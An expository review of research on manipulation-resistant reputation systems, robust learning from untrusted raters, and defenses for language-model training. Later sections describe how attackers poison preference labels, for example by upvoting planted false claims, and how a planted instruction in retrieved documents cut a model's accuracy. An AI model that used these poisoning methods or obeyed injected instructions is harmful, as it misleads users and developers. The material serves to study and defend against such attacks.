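In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) used an information-based measure of harm and found that camouflage is far from the worst that attackers can do when they vary their behavior over time.

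In their model, an advisor observes whether something is good or bad, with both equally likely, and then rates it. A user who has heard nothing has one bit of uncertainty about what the advisor saw. A rating that is always true removes the whole bit. If a rating is true with probability t, it removes

1 + t log₂ t + (1 − t) log₂(1 − t)

bits on average. This is 0.28 for t = 0.8 and zero for t = 0.5. For t = 0.3 it is 0.12, because a rating that is usually false is still informative to a user who reverses it. The total over all ratings is the information leakage, and the most harmful attack is the one that leaks least. If only 30% of advisors are honest, for example, the attackers shouldn't always lie. They should tell the truth two times in seven, so that a rating is true exactly half the time.

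The harm also depends on whether users later find out if a rating was true. "Blind" users never do, while "aware" users always do. The table shows how many of the five possible bits a user gets from five ratings by one advisor, who is honest with probability 0.8 (the figures follow from the paper's theorems).

| Attackers' strategy | Blind user | Aware user |
|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 1.39 | 4.28 |
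| Tell the truth three times, then lie | 3.56 | 4.28 |
| Most harmful strategy | 1.39 | 3.29 |

Camouflage helps blind users, because they get three true ratings and never extend any trust in return. It harms aware users exactly as much as lying from the start does. In the most harmful attack on aware users, every sequence of true and false ratings is equally likely, except that attackers never tell the truth all five times, since honest advisors already produce that sequence. An attacker therefore starts with the truth slightly less than half the time. The longer he has told only the truth, the more likely he is to lie next. After his first lie, each later rating is equally likely to be true or false.

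Checking past ratings makes it much harder for attackers to make ratings completely uninformative. For blind users, who don't check, this is possible whenever at least half of the advisors are dishonest. For aware users, who do check, at least 31 of every 32 advisors must be dishonest over five ratings, and 1,023 of every 1,024 over ten. Numerical results suggest that the same thresholds apply to users who judge past ratings imperfectly, as long as their judgments are not pure guesswork.

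Camouflage is still unsafe to ignore despite these results. The measure assumes that a user interprets ratings as well as someone who knows the attackers' strategy, including when the camouflage ends. The store in the opening example doesn't know when it ends. The measure also treats every rating as equally important, whereas the criminal tells the truth about apps that matter little to him and lies about the one that matters most.

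### An expert who lies and then rebuilds his record

A store could instead use multiplicative weights, a standard method for learning whom to trust. Every source starts with the same weight, and the forecast is the weighted average of the sources' predictions. Whenever a source is wrong, the method multiplies its weight by a fixed penalty factor, such as one half, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

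*Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) tests this method with two sources. The honest source is right with probability μ in each round. The malicious source knows the correct answer, which is 0 or 1, and tries to maximize the forecaster's total loss, the sum of the distances between forecasts and answers. The model comes from *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020). If the malicious source must decide before the first round when to lie, the forecaster's average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as the honest source's.

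An attacker who watches the weights can do better by lying only when his weight is one half. If the honest source is right when he lies, the attacker's weight falls to one third. He then tells the truth until the honest source makes a mistake, which restores his weight to one half. If both sources are wrong, the weights don't change.

Suppose the honest source is right 80% of the time. In the long run, the attacker has a weight of one half in 20% of the rounds, and his lies in those rounds cause an average loss of 0.6. In the other 80%, he tells the truth and the average loss is 0.133. The overall average is 0.227, compared with 0.2 for the honest source alone. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the long-run average above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here.

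The attack exploits the severity of the penalty. A single mistake by the honest source gives the attacker back a sixth of the total weight. If each mistake reduced a source's weight by only 10% before rescaling, the same strategy would raise the average loss only to 0.204. But a mild penalty makes the forecaster slow to abandon a source that always lies.

The remedy is a penalty that becomes milder over time. Bayraktar and colleagues base their proof on a textbook theorem about a rule that recalculates all the weights in every round t. Before rescaling, the weight of each source is

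exp(−η × its errors so far), with η = √(8 ln 2 / t).

After N rounds, the total loss exceeds the loss of the better source by at most about 1.18√N + 0.3, however the attacker behaves. In the example, this limits the expected loss over 10,000 rounds to about 2,118. Following only the honest source would lose 2,000, and using the fixed penalty of one half would lose 2,267 under the simple attack. The limit falls below the fixed penalty's loss under that attack only after about 2,000 rounds.

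However, the update formula printed in the paper is a different rule, and camouflage defeats it. It multiplies the previous round's weights by the current penalty, so errors from early rounds keep their severe penalties forever, while later errors receive mild ones. An attacker who tells the truth for 6,400 rounds gains enough of an advantage to lie for the remaining 3,600 and keep most of the weight almost to the end. The forecaster then loses about 3,500. A forecaster using the textbook rule stops following the attacker around round 8,000, when the attacker has made as many errors as the honest source, and loses about 2,000.

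The textbook rule thus limits the harm an attacker can do to little more than his earned trust allows. The theorem also covers larger groups, with the logarithm of the number of sources replacing ln 2, so adding a thousand fake accounts to one honest source roughly triples the limit on the extra loss. The theorem still weights all errors equally and requires the store to learn the correct answer after every round.

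### Influence that a rater has to earn

In a recommender system, the person who receives a recommendation can supply that answer. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe the influence limiter, a method they introduced in 2007 that uses a person's later ratings to set how much other raters can influence that person's recommendations.

1. As ratings of an item arrive, update the prediction of whether the target user will like it.
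2. When the target user rates the item, calculate how much each earlier rating increased or reduced the prediction's error.
3. Add any reduction to the rater's credit and subtract any increase.
4. On the next item, scale down the rater's influence so that the harm cannot exceed the rater's credit plus a small allowance c/n, even in the worst case.

The designer chooses n, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c, the total damage it may suffer from them. Each account can do at most c/n net damage, so n accounts can do at most c in total, whatever share of the raters is honest.

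The limiter prevents an attacker from gaining trust by favorably rating apps that are already popular. If the system already predicts that users will like a popular calculator app, another favorable rating doesn't change the prediction, so the rater gains no influence. Because a rater gains influence only by improving predictions, an attacker first has to improve them about as much as he wants to worsen them later.

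Suppose a new rater has an allowance of 0.001, and wants to raise the predicted chance that a user will like an app from 0.5 to 0.9. If the user turned out to dislike the app, the squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, so the full change could do 0.56 of harm. The limiter allows an increase to only about 0.501. If the user likes the app, the rater earns almost another 0.001 of credit and can have twice as much influence next time. If every app starts from a prediction of 0.5 and the rater is always right, the rater earns enough credit for the full change after eleven ratings.

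During those eleven ratings, the limiter discards most of what an honest newcomer could contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the resulting increase in prediction error, summed over all the items an honest rater rates, is at most of order log(n/c). The logarithm comes from the repeated doubling of credit, so protecting against a thousand times as many fake accounts requires about ten more doublings in the example.

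They also prove that any recommender with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from every honest rater. An attacker can open many accounts that rate at random, and some of them will do well by chance. A system can't distinguish these from informed newcomers until it has seen many ratings, so it must limit the influence of both until then. This waiting period grows without limit as n grows. A recommender that could withstand any number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore honest raters entirely.

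The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might submit a rating that does little harm now but makes the recommender misjudge other items later. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious here than in a prediction market, because an attacker who knows the recommendation algorithm can easily predict the later effects. An attacker can also build up credit on items of little importance and use it on an important one, unless the designer measures errors by the damage they could cause.

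### Deciding who should deal with whom

The influence limiter works for one target user, who must rate enough items for others to earn credit. In a large online market, most users meet a given merchant only once, and those who report on the merchant may be lying. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) shows that honest users can still learn whom to trust by combining their experiences.

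His model has N users and T rounds. In each round, two users get the chance to interact. If both accept, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only their own payoff. If either refuses, both receive zero. The honest set H consists of the users who follow the protocol, and the others may do anything. The protocol assumes that users have verifiable identities, can broadcast messages to everyone, and share a public source of random numbers.

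Christiano measures regret against the benchmark OPT(H), the total payoff the honest users would have received if they had interacted only with each other. The honest users could reach this total if they knew in advance who the others were.

The model also covers users who choose movies or merchants. The designer treats each merchant as a user who always accepts and has a payoff of zero. The set H then contains the honest customers and whichever merchants would have given them the highest total payoff, so the benchmark is the best fixed list of merchants chosen in hindsight. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) notes that a merchant's quality may change over time. But since the benchmark list is fixed, some camouflage can still succeed. Suppose a merchant gives customers a payoff of 1 in each of 600 rounds and then −1 in each of the next 400. The best fixed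 list includes him, for a total of 200, although customers who left after round 600 would have received 600.

### Learning a matrix of trust

The algorithm has to do well for every possible set of honest users separately, rather than maximize the total reported payoff, which dishonest users could easily inflate by reporting enormous satisfaction with a dishonest merchant. It keeps a matrix P whose entry for each pair of users is the probability that they will interact if they meet. All entries start at 1, so everyone initially trusts everyone else.

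1. When users a and b meet, let them interact with probability P_ab.
2. If they interact, collect the reported payoff and divide it by P_ab. This makes up for the meetings at which they didn't interact. For example, a payoff of −1 at a probability of 0.1 counts as −10.
3. Use all the payoffs so far to choose two numbers for every pair, J_ab for "join" and C_ab for "cut".
4. Replace P_ab with (1 − J_ab − C_ab)P_ab + J_ab.

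If P_ab is 0.6, J_ab is 0.1 and C_ab is 0.2, the new value of P_ab is 0.52. If J_ab and C_ab stayed the same, P_ab would gradually approach J_ab/(J_ab + C_ab), which is one third in this example.

The proof depends on the algorithm learning how to change trust rather than learning the right level of trust directly. Suppose the members of some honest set are doing much worse than their benchmark. They would then have benefited from an adjustment that increased trust within the set and reduced their trust in outsiders. False reports about interactions credited to outsiders can't hide this benefit, because the adjustment doesn't affect those interactions. But the learning method guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind would have done much better than the adjustments the algorithm made, so no honest set can be doing much worse than its benchmark.

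There are too many possible honest sets to check each one. Christiano instead uses semidefinite programming, a way of optimizing over matrices that computers can carry out in a reasonable time. The matrices represent overlapping possibilities about which users belong together, so the algorithm does not have to choose a single honest set.

Trust must change slowly, because the algorithm chooses each adjustment for the previous matrix but the proof needs it to suit the current one. The algorithm also keeps every entry of the matrix above a small minimum, so even a user who has cheated many times gets occasional chances to interact with others. If η is the speed of learning, the regret is at most of order

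ρ(√η × T + N/η).

The first term includes the cost of that minimum, and the second is the cost of learning slowly. Setting η to (N/T)^(2/3) balances them and gives

ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

The guarantee holds simultaneously for every set of users who follow the protocol, even a small minority. Horror fans and comedy fans, for example, can each treat the other group's ratings as noise and still get a guarantee. In a one-off choice, no rule can protect two honest sets with no member in common, because it has to give one answer. Here the two groups can receive different recommendations, and the guarantee allows them some loss while the algorithm learns. The bound is uninformative when there are no more rounds than users, because it then allows the largest possible loss.

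Christiano also proves that every algorithm has a regret of at least order ρ√(NT) in some cases. Suppose a fair coin decides every payoff, so no algorithm can earn more than zero on average. Someone who looks back at the results can still start with half the users and add each remaining user whose payoffs with the chosen group happened to be positive. By luck, the members of the resulting group would have done well by dealing only with each other, and a guarantee for every set of users must cover this group too.

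The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of (T/N)^(1/6), which is about 3 after 1,000 rounds per user. Christiano thinks the lower bound is probably achievable. His later thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), simplifies the algorithm but does not close the gap.

### Doing favors for strangers

Christiano illustrates the guarantee with a community whose members can do each other favors. In each round, Alice can help Bob at a cost of 1. The favor gives Bob an expected benefit of 1 + s, where s is the surplus, but his actual benefit is either 0 or ρ. If Bob reports no benefit, others can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice only pretended to help, or Bob is lying.

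If a share α of the users is honest and there are r = T/N rounds per user, the average honest user would gain αsr by helping only honest users. The protocol guarantees

αsr − (a constant) × ρr^(2/3)/α.

The proof doesn't give the constant, so the figures below assume it is 1 for illustration. With ρ = 2, s = 0.5 and half the users honest, the guarantee is 0.25r − 4r^(2/3). It becomes positive only after 4,096 rounds per user. By then, each user has had about 8,192 opportunities to give or receive a favor, since every round involves two users. After 64,000 rounds per user, the guarantee reaches 60% of the benchmark.

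The number of rounds required is (ρ/(α²s))³, so it depends on the sixth power of the honest share.

| Share of honest users | Rounds per user before the guarantee is positive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 120 |
| 50% | 4,096 |
| 25% | 262,144 |
| 10% | 64 million |

The guarantee therefore does cover minorities, but in this example a minority of 10% would never reach the point of benefiting from it. If regret matched the rate of the lower bound, the 4,096 rounds would fall to 256. Christiano similarly estimates that improving the bound could reduce the requirement from tens of thousands of interactions per user to hundreds, and he notes that the protocol may do better in practice than in the worst case.

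Favors also need to be tracked, because Alice gives something up and Bob benefits. Honest users should be willing to help now and receive help later, but a cheat will keep taking favors without returning them. The protocol gives everyone a balance of 1 in a digital currency, and Bob pays Alice after a favor. Christiano first set each payment equal to the value received, but honest users could run out of money. Manipulators could cause this deliberately by doing many favors and hoarding the currency.

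He therefore makes the value of a payment depend on how much it changes the logarithm of a user's balance. The same payment counts for more as the payer's balance approaches zero, so nobody can run out completely. After the payment, Alice and Bob have the same effective payoff, which is the average of their actual payoffs weighted by their balances. If both have a balance of 1, a favor that lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 2 counts as 0.5 for each of them. If Bob's balance has fallen to 0.25, the same favor counts as −0.4, and the trust algorithm learns to stop such favors, so a user who only takes favors stops receiving them.

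This method works if, before each interaction, both honest users can expect the same payoff. That is true of favors when Alice is as likely to get a chance to help Bob as he is to get a chance to help her. When expected payoffs differ, the guarantee requires either real payments between users or a setting in which only one side has a payoff, as with movies.

### What stands in the way of using it

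Christiano describes the protocol as far from practical. A central planner, or every user running an identical copy of the planner's program, has to process all the reports. The thesis puts the time for each step at more than the square of the number of users. Christiano hopes that a faster method based on random walks could spread the work among users, but that method would have to resist manipulation.

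The protocol also assumes that honest users follow it but gives them no incentive to. A user who understates the benefit of a favor pays less for it. Someone who does this constantly will soon run out of partners, but a user who lies a little can come out ahead. Christiano argues that this problem is unavoidable in general, because a theorem by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite implies that, even with two users, no protocol can achieve his full guarantee while making it in everyone's interest to comply. The influence limiter avoids this conflict, because a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

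Interactions must also happen one at a time, so that each pair can use the reports of all earlier pairs. If m pairs interact simultaneously, the regret of Christiano's protocol is at least of order m. For example, a dishonest merchant could cheat a thousand customers before the first complaint arrives.

The protocol only helps a user decide whether to accept a proposed interaction, not which of a hundred merchants is best. Christiano shows in the thesis that finding the best merchant is much harder when users learn only about the merchant they chose and no statistical assumptions link their experiences. In the worst case, pooling reports is then hardly better than having every user try the merchants alone. The problem is easier if each decision also reveals how the alternatives would have performed. With 100 decisions per user and a tenth of the users dishonest, manipulation then adds a regret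 of only about 3 per user, again ignoring constants.

Fake accounts remain a serious weakness. The protocol limits the damage from each dishonest user to order ρr^(2/3), but an attacker can register many users. An attacker who adds enough accounts to reduce the honest share from 50% to 10% moves the favors example from the second row of the table to the last. Christiano suggests requiring every newcomer to post a deposit that covers the damage a user can do, and refunding it after good behavior. Honest newcomers would have to be able to afford the deposit.

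His thesis offers another defense, based on a network of friendships. Fake accounts are easy to create, but honest people have few of them as friends. If every user has d friends and a share φ of all friendship links leads from an honest user to a dishonest one, N(φ + log(d)/d) replaces the number of users N in the regret bound. With d = 100 and φ = 0.01, this multiplies N by about 0.056 and reduces the bound by roughly 60%. The improvement lasts only as long as honest users are careful about whom they befriend, since an attacker can send friend requests from every account he creates.

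## Ratings and preference labels when most raters may be dishonest

When accounts are easy to create, an attacker may run most of the accounts that rate an app. Suppose 1,000 accounts score an app's privacy from 0 to 10, and the store knows only that at least 200 of them are honest. The scores form five groups of 200, centered on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the scores within each group vary about as much as honest scores usually do. Any of the five could be the honest group, with the attacker running the other 800 accounts. Any single score a rule returns will be at least four points from the honest group's center in one of these cases. More generally, no rule can guarantee accuracy for two possible honest groups that have no accounts in common, and this example has five such groups. Recruiting more honest raters doesn't help if the attacker can add accounts to his groups just as fast.

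In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study what a rule can achieve when only a share α of the reports is honest, even if α is far below one half. The rule can return several answers instead of one, or the designer can obtain a few reports known to be honest.

### A short list of answers

In list-decodable learning, a rule returns a list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the right answer. In the example, the list would be 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. It doesn't need to be much longer, because 1,000 reports contain at most five separate groups of 200.

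Charikar and colleagues prove that the list needs at most

1/((1 − t)α)

candidates, rounded down, where the designer chooses t between 0 and one half. A larger t allows more candidates but makes the best one more accurate, since the error bound is proportional to

√(log(2/α)/(αt)).

With α = 0.2, the list has at most five candidates if t is below one sixth, and at most ten if t is one half. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.5 doubles the maximum length and cuts the error bound by 55%.

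Their method works roughly as follows.

1. Fit a separate answer to each report, but require all the answers to lie within one small ellipse.
2. Remove the reports that stretch the ellipse most, and repeat.
3. Sort the remaining answers into clusters, run the method again on each cluster, and return one candidate per cluster.

Dishonest reports can affect the answers fitted to honest reports only by changing the shape of the ellipse. They stand out as outliers if they change it a lot, and they do little harm if they stay close to the honest reports.

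This is most useful when each report contains many numbers. Suppose the goal is to estimate an average, and honest reports have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. For α = 0.2, the best candidate is within about 3.4Cσ of the true average, where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. That may be too imprecise to help when each report is a single number, but if each report contains 10,000 numbers that vary independently, a typical honest report is itself about 100σ from the average.

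The guarantee is much weaker for learning to sort things into two classes. In an example with the logistic loss, a standard measure of error for such tasks, Charikar and colleagues find that their bound is no better than what a rule could achieve by ignoring the data. This matters for language models because developers usually fit preference labels with the same loss.

### Choosing from the list with a trusted sample

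In semi-verified learning, the designer has a large set of untrusted reports and a few trusted ones. About log(m) trusted reports are enough to choose among m candidates. Suppose the right candidate fits every trusted report, while each wrong one fits each report independently with probability one half. With four wrong candidates, the chance that any of them fits all ten of ten trusted reports is at most 0.4%. With twice as many wrong candidates, one more trusted report gives the same bound.

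The trusted reports would often be too few to answer the question alone. With 10,000 numbers per report, the average of ten trusted reports is about 32σ from the true average, so the untrusted reports can still improve the estimate a great deal.

A method that needs only a few trusted reports can also produce a list of candidate answers without any trusted reports. If the method needs two, for example, the designer can draw 100 random pairs from the untrusted reports and compute an answer from each. With α = 0.2, at least one pair is entirely honest with probability 0.98.

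The final answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only lists of rough candidates, and studies how to make them more precise. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a program can learn a simple cutoff, such as the score above which an essay passes, from a crowd in which most workers are adversarial and the others make random mistakes.

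### Rating more items than the manager can check

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as translations written by online workers. Each rater scores a limited number of randomly assigned items. A share α of the raters is reliable, while the others may collude and know how the reliable ones behave. After everyone else has finished, the manager rates some random items himself.

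Two raters have rarely rated the same items, so the method cannot compare them directly. It first estimates a list of favorites for each rater, under a constraint that makes many of the lists similar. It then scores the lists against the manager's own ratings, averages the best-scoring share α, and converts the average into a single selection.

The manager's own ratings are necessary if α is below one half. Without them, attackers could imitate the reliable raters exactly but shuffle the items, praising a bad translation wherever a reliable rater praises a good one. The raters' ratings alone would give no reason to prefer either group.

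The number of items the manager must check doesn't grow with the number of raters. If a fraction α of the raters is reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, and the manager only has to find out which of them agrees with him. He can do this by checking a random sample of items, because the sample's accuracy depends on its own size rather than on the total number of items.

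Suppose he wants the best share β of the items and accepts an average quality up to q below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of raters and items, the theorem requires him to check on the order of

log(1/(αβq))/(βq²)

items, and each rater to score on the order of

1/(βα³q⁴).

The next table sets β and q to 0.1. It also sets the constants to 1 because the theorem doesn't give them, so the table shows only how the bounds change.

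| Reliable share α | Items the manager checks | Items each rater scores |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,800 | 195,000 |
| 40% | 5,500 | 1.6 million |
| 20% | 6,200 | 12.5 million |
| 10% | 6,900 | 100 million |

Halving the reliable share hardly changes the manager's work but multiplies each rater's by eight. No human rater could do this much. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' bound is probably far from optimal, and the improvement they hope for would lower it to about 1,600 items for α = 0.2. The manager's bound is already close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

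Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. Their errors must also be independent, so a misleading feature that fools all of them would break the guarantee. If reliable raters match the manager's yes-or-no verdict only 60% of the time, the guarantee permits three times as much loss of quality as when their ratings match his on average. To restore the original limit, each rater would have to score 81 times as many items, and the manager would have to check more than nine times as many.

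### Planting a claim through user feedback

Developers of language models ask people which of two answers is better and use these preference labels in training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict the labels, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the standard model assumes that people prefer the first with probability

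exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model. Some companies also collect upvotes and downvotes from ordinary users, which makes it easy for attackers to submit dishonest votes.

Random errors in a small share of the labels do limited harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models after swapping a share of the labels at random. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average difference between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, this took 32.6%. When half the labels were swapped, they contained no information, and the model tended to give longer answers higher rewards.

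A deliberate attack can succeed with far fewer labels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. To plant a claim about an invented animal called a wag, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists. When the model gives the false answer, the attacker upvotes it. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to repeat the false claim, even when nobody mentions a coin.

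They trained a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, the model chose the false one 51% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. This rose to 65% when the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to his prompts. In a second test, the attacker planted false financial news, which raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement from 34% to 81%. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%.

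The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them malicious, the model didn't repeat the claims about wags or the false news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious examples among 10,000, it repeated them in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after the original attack with 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to contradict what it knows.

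Most of these results come from a training method that uses separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the reported effect was 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This is several times smaller than the main results, although the paper calls it comparable.

The test with 10,000 ordinary examples shows why the attacker's share of all labels can be misleading. Few honest users vote on any one false headline, and none vote on wags, so an attacker who supplies 1% of all labels can supply nearly all the labels about his claim. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that malicious examples all push the model in one direction while ordinary ones push it in unrelated directions. A developer who relies on an honest majority therefore needs that majority on every subject an attacker might choose.

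An attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them to mislead training, according to a theoretical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). An employee who labels existing comparisons can flip the labels instead, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) uses linear programming to reduce the number of flips such an attack needs.

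### Labelers who want to steer the model

A labeler may also lie to get a model that suits him better. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with two labelers and two answers. One labeler cares only about accuracy and the other only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both labelers are truthful, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If the first labeler claims to dislike friendliness as much as he likes accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. His benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

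The damage can be greater with more labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can make a published RLHF method almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody really cares about.

A rule is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by lying. A classic theorem about voting implies that such a rule must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options. With k labelers, its worst-case value is at most 1/k of the best possible total, so with ten labelers the rule could lose 90% of that total. Following a randomly chosen labeler guarantees 1/k of the best total, provided nobody's benefit is ever negative. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this random choice as its main example of a strategyproof rule.

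To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and assume that the model can adjust every feature of its answers independently. Their rule estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and chooses the model that does best under the least favorable values consistent with the data. Exaggeration then achieves little, because a labeler who already values friendliness more than the median can't move the median by claiming to value it even more. The example with answers A and B violates the independence assumption, because the developer can't get more accuracy without giving up friendliness.

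If each labeler provides n labels about d features, the possible gain from lying is of order √(d/n). When everyone is truthful, the rule still falls short of the best total by up to order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the labels cover the possible answers. The second term is a price for using the median. Even if all ten labelers have identical preferences, the bound is ten times as large as for one labeler alone, and each would need 100 times as many labels to make up for it.

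The first term is supposed to vanish as labelers are added, but this requires the median preference to be close to the average. Suppose 60% of labelers slightly dislike a feature, with a value of −0.1, and 40% like it a lot, with a value of 1. The average is 0.34, so the group benefits on average from the feature, but the median is −0.1, so the rule leaves the feature out. Adding more labelers with the same mix of preferences wouldn't change this.

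Another approach is to reward honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a rule that gives truthful workers more long-term influence or pay than those who lie, while the average regret approaches zero.

### Training on labels that someone may have changed

Corruption-robust reward learning assumes a limit on how many labels an attacker can change, but nothing about his motives. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows him to inspect the data and alter a share γ of the comparisons, including the labels and the descriptions of what people compared. Its simplest method fits a reward model, drops the share γ of labels that are least likely under that model, fits it again to the rest, and repeats. It then uses a robust method to train a model that does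 well under the estimated rewards.

If the data cover all relevant situations well, the bound on the loss compared with the best model is nearly proportional to γ. With less complete data, the bound grows with the square root of γ or, under a different condition, its fourth root. Cutting γ from 16% to 1% would reduce these bounds to about a sixteenth, a quarter and a half, respectively. All three rely on the assumption that rewards depend linearly on known features.

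The designer has to set γ, the share of labels to drop, and the method drops that share even if nobody has changed any labels. The guarantee is therefore no better when nobody attacks. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 90 prefer the first. An ordinary reward model estimates that people prefer it 90% of the time. If γ is 10%, the method drops the ten dissenting labels and pushes the estimate as close to 100% as its other limits allow.

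In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate the harm a defense itself does separately from the harm an attack can still do. They study a simplified form of DPO in which flipping a label shifts that comparison's gradient by a fixed amount. The size of the shift depends on how different the two answers are, so the designer can compute it before training. If an attacker may flip up to K labels, the defense removes the K comparisons with the largest shifts, without trying to guess which labels are false.

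Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 500. Flipping a label would shift that comparison's gradient by 0.2 for 500 of the comparisons and by 0.02 for the rest. Without a defense, an attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.010. After the defense removes the 500 most sensitive comparisons, the attacker can shift it by only about 0.001, but removing them can cause an error of up to 0.011 even if nobody attacks.

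The paper's general limit on the error caused by trimming comparisons always includes the most error an attacker could cause without the defense, so the formula alone can't show that trimming is worthwhile. The actual error may be much smaller if the removed comparisons resemble the rest. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped the most sensitive labels. They also propose gradually reducing the weight of those comparisons instead of dropping them, which loses less honest information but leaves the attacker more influence.

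### When the outliers are an honest minority

Suppose 5% of an app's raters use screen readers, which read text aloud for blind people, and everyone else gives the app an 8. The screen reader users give it a 1. Their ratings are honest and accurate, because the app doesn't work for them. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest 10% of scores discards every 1 and comes out to 8.

Preference labels raise the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that some tasks have no single correct preference, since a cautious answer may be welcome in a safety-critical field and annoying in casual conversation. Software that searches for errors can easily mistake such disagreement for noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in common datasets and estimated that nearly half the labels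 in some were noisy, but it also notes that people disagree more about ambiguous questions. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) includes noisy labels in "minority preferences" and tries to correct for the influence of the whole group, favoring labels that agree with the general public. This may improve a model for most users but make it worse for those who really do have unusual tastes.

Robust rules can also become less secure when honest sources differ, as happens when a model is trained across machines that hold different data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested groups of auditors who each used their own questions to measure whether a language model treats groups of people differently. Two robust rules failed as the auditors' questions became more varied. An attacker could move the result only from one honest value to another, but those values were now far apart.

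No rule that uses only the reports can solve this problem completely, because an attacker can copy the reports of an honest minority. The available remedies therefore either need extra information or avoid choosing between the groups.

A list of candidates can preserve a minority's answer if the minority is large enough and its answer differs enough from the others. But protecting a group of 5% means setting α to 0.05, which allows 20 to 40 candidates, and an attacker with 5% of the accounts can get a candidate onto the list too. If the store then uses a trusted sample to choose a single winner, it discards the minority's answer.

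The store could instead use the trusted sample to measure how large each honest group is. Suppose it verifies 200 randomly chosen real users, and ten of them give the app about a 1. It could give that score a weight of 5%, however many accounts report it. A thousand fake accounts with a score of 4 would get no weight if no verified user agreed with them. Fake accounts could still shift a real group's average slightly by posing as members, but they couldn't increase the group's weight. This method takes far more trusted reports than choosing a winner, and it works only if the people who agree to verification are typical of all users.

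The store can avoid the choice if it can give different users different answers. Christiano's protocol does this by letting each group of honest users learn whom to trust. Screen-reader users could see a score of 1 while others see an 8. This doesn't help when the store has to decide whether to block an app for everyone, or when a company trains one model for all its customers.

How a defense chooses which labels to remove also affects minority opinions. Mandal and colleagues' method drops the labels that fit worst, so it removes minority opinions first. Yang and colleagues' defense ignores which answer a labeler preferred, so it is no more likely to remove a dissenting label than a majority label on the same comparison. However, it removes the comparisons whose answers differ most, which may be the ones that matter most to a minority.

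## Language models that answer from documents or agents that may be planted

An attacker who can't influence a model's training may still influence what it reads afterwards. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches the documents that best match a question, often about ten, and a language model writes its answer from them. This gives the model facts newer than its training data, but it also lets anyone who can publish a web page become a source.

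The model usually reads the question and all the documents as one text. A single planted document can therefore change how the model treats the others, for example by including an instruction to ignore them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), using questions about recent news and Mistral-7B, a small open model. One planted instruction among ten documents cut its accuracy from 69% to 5%.

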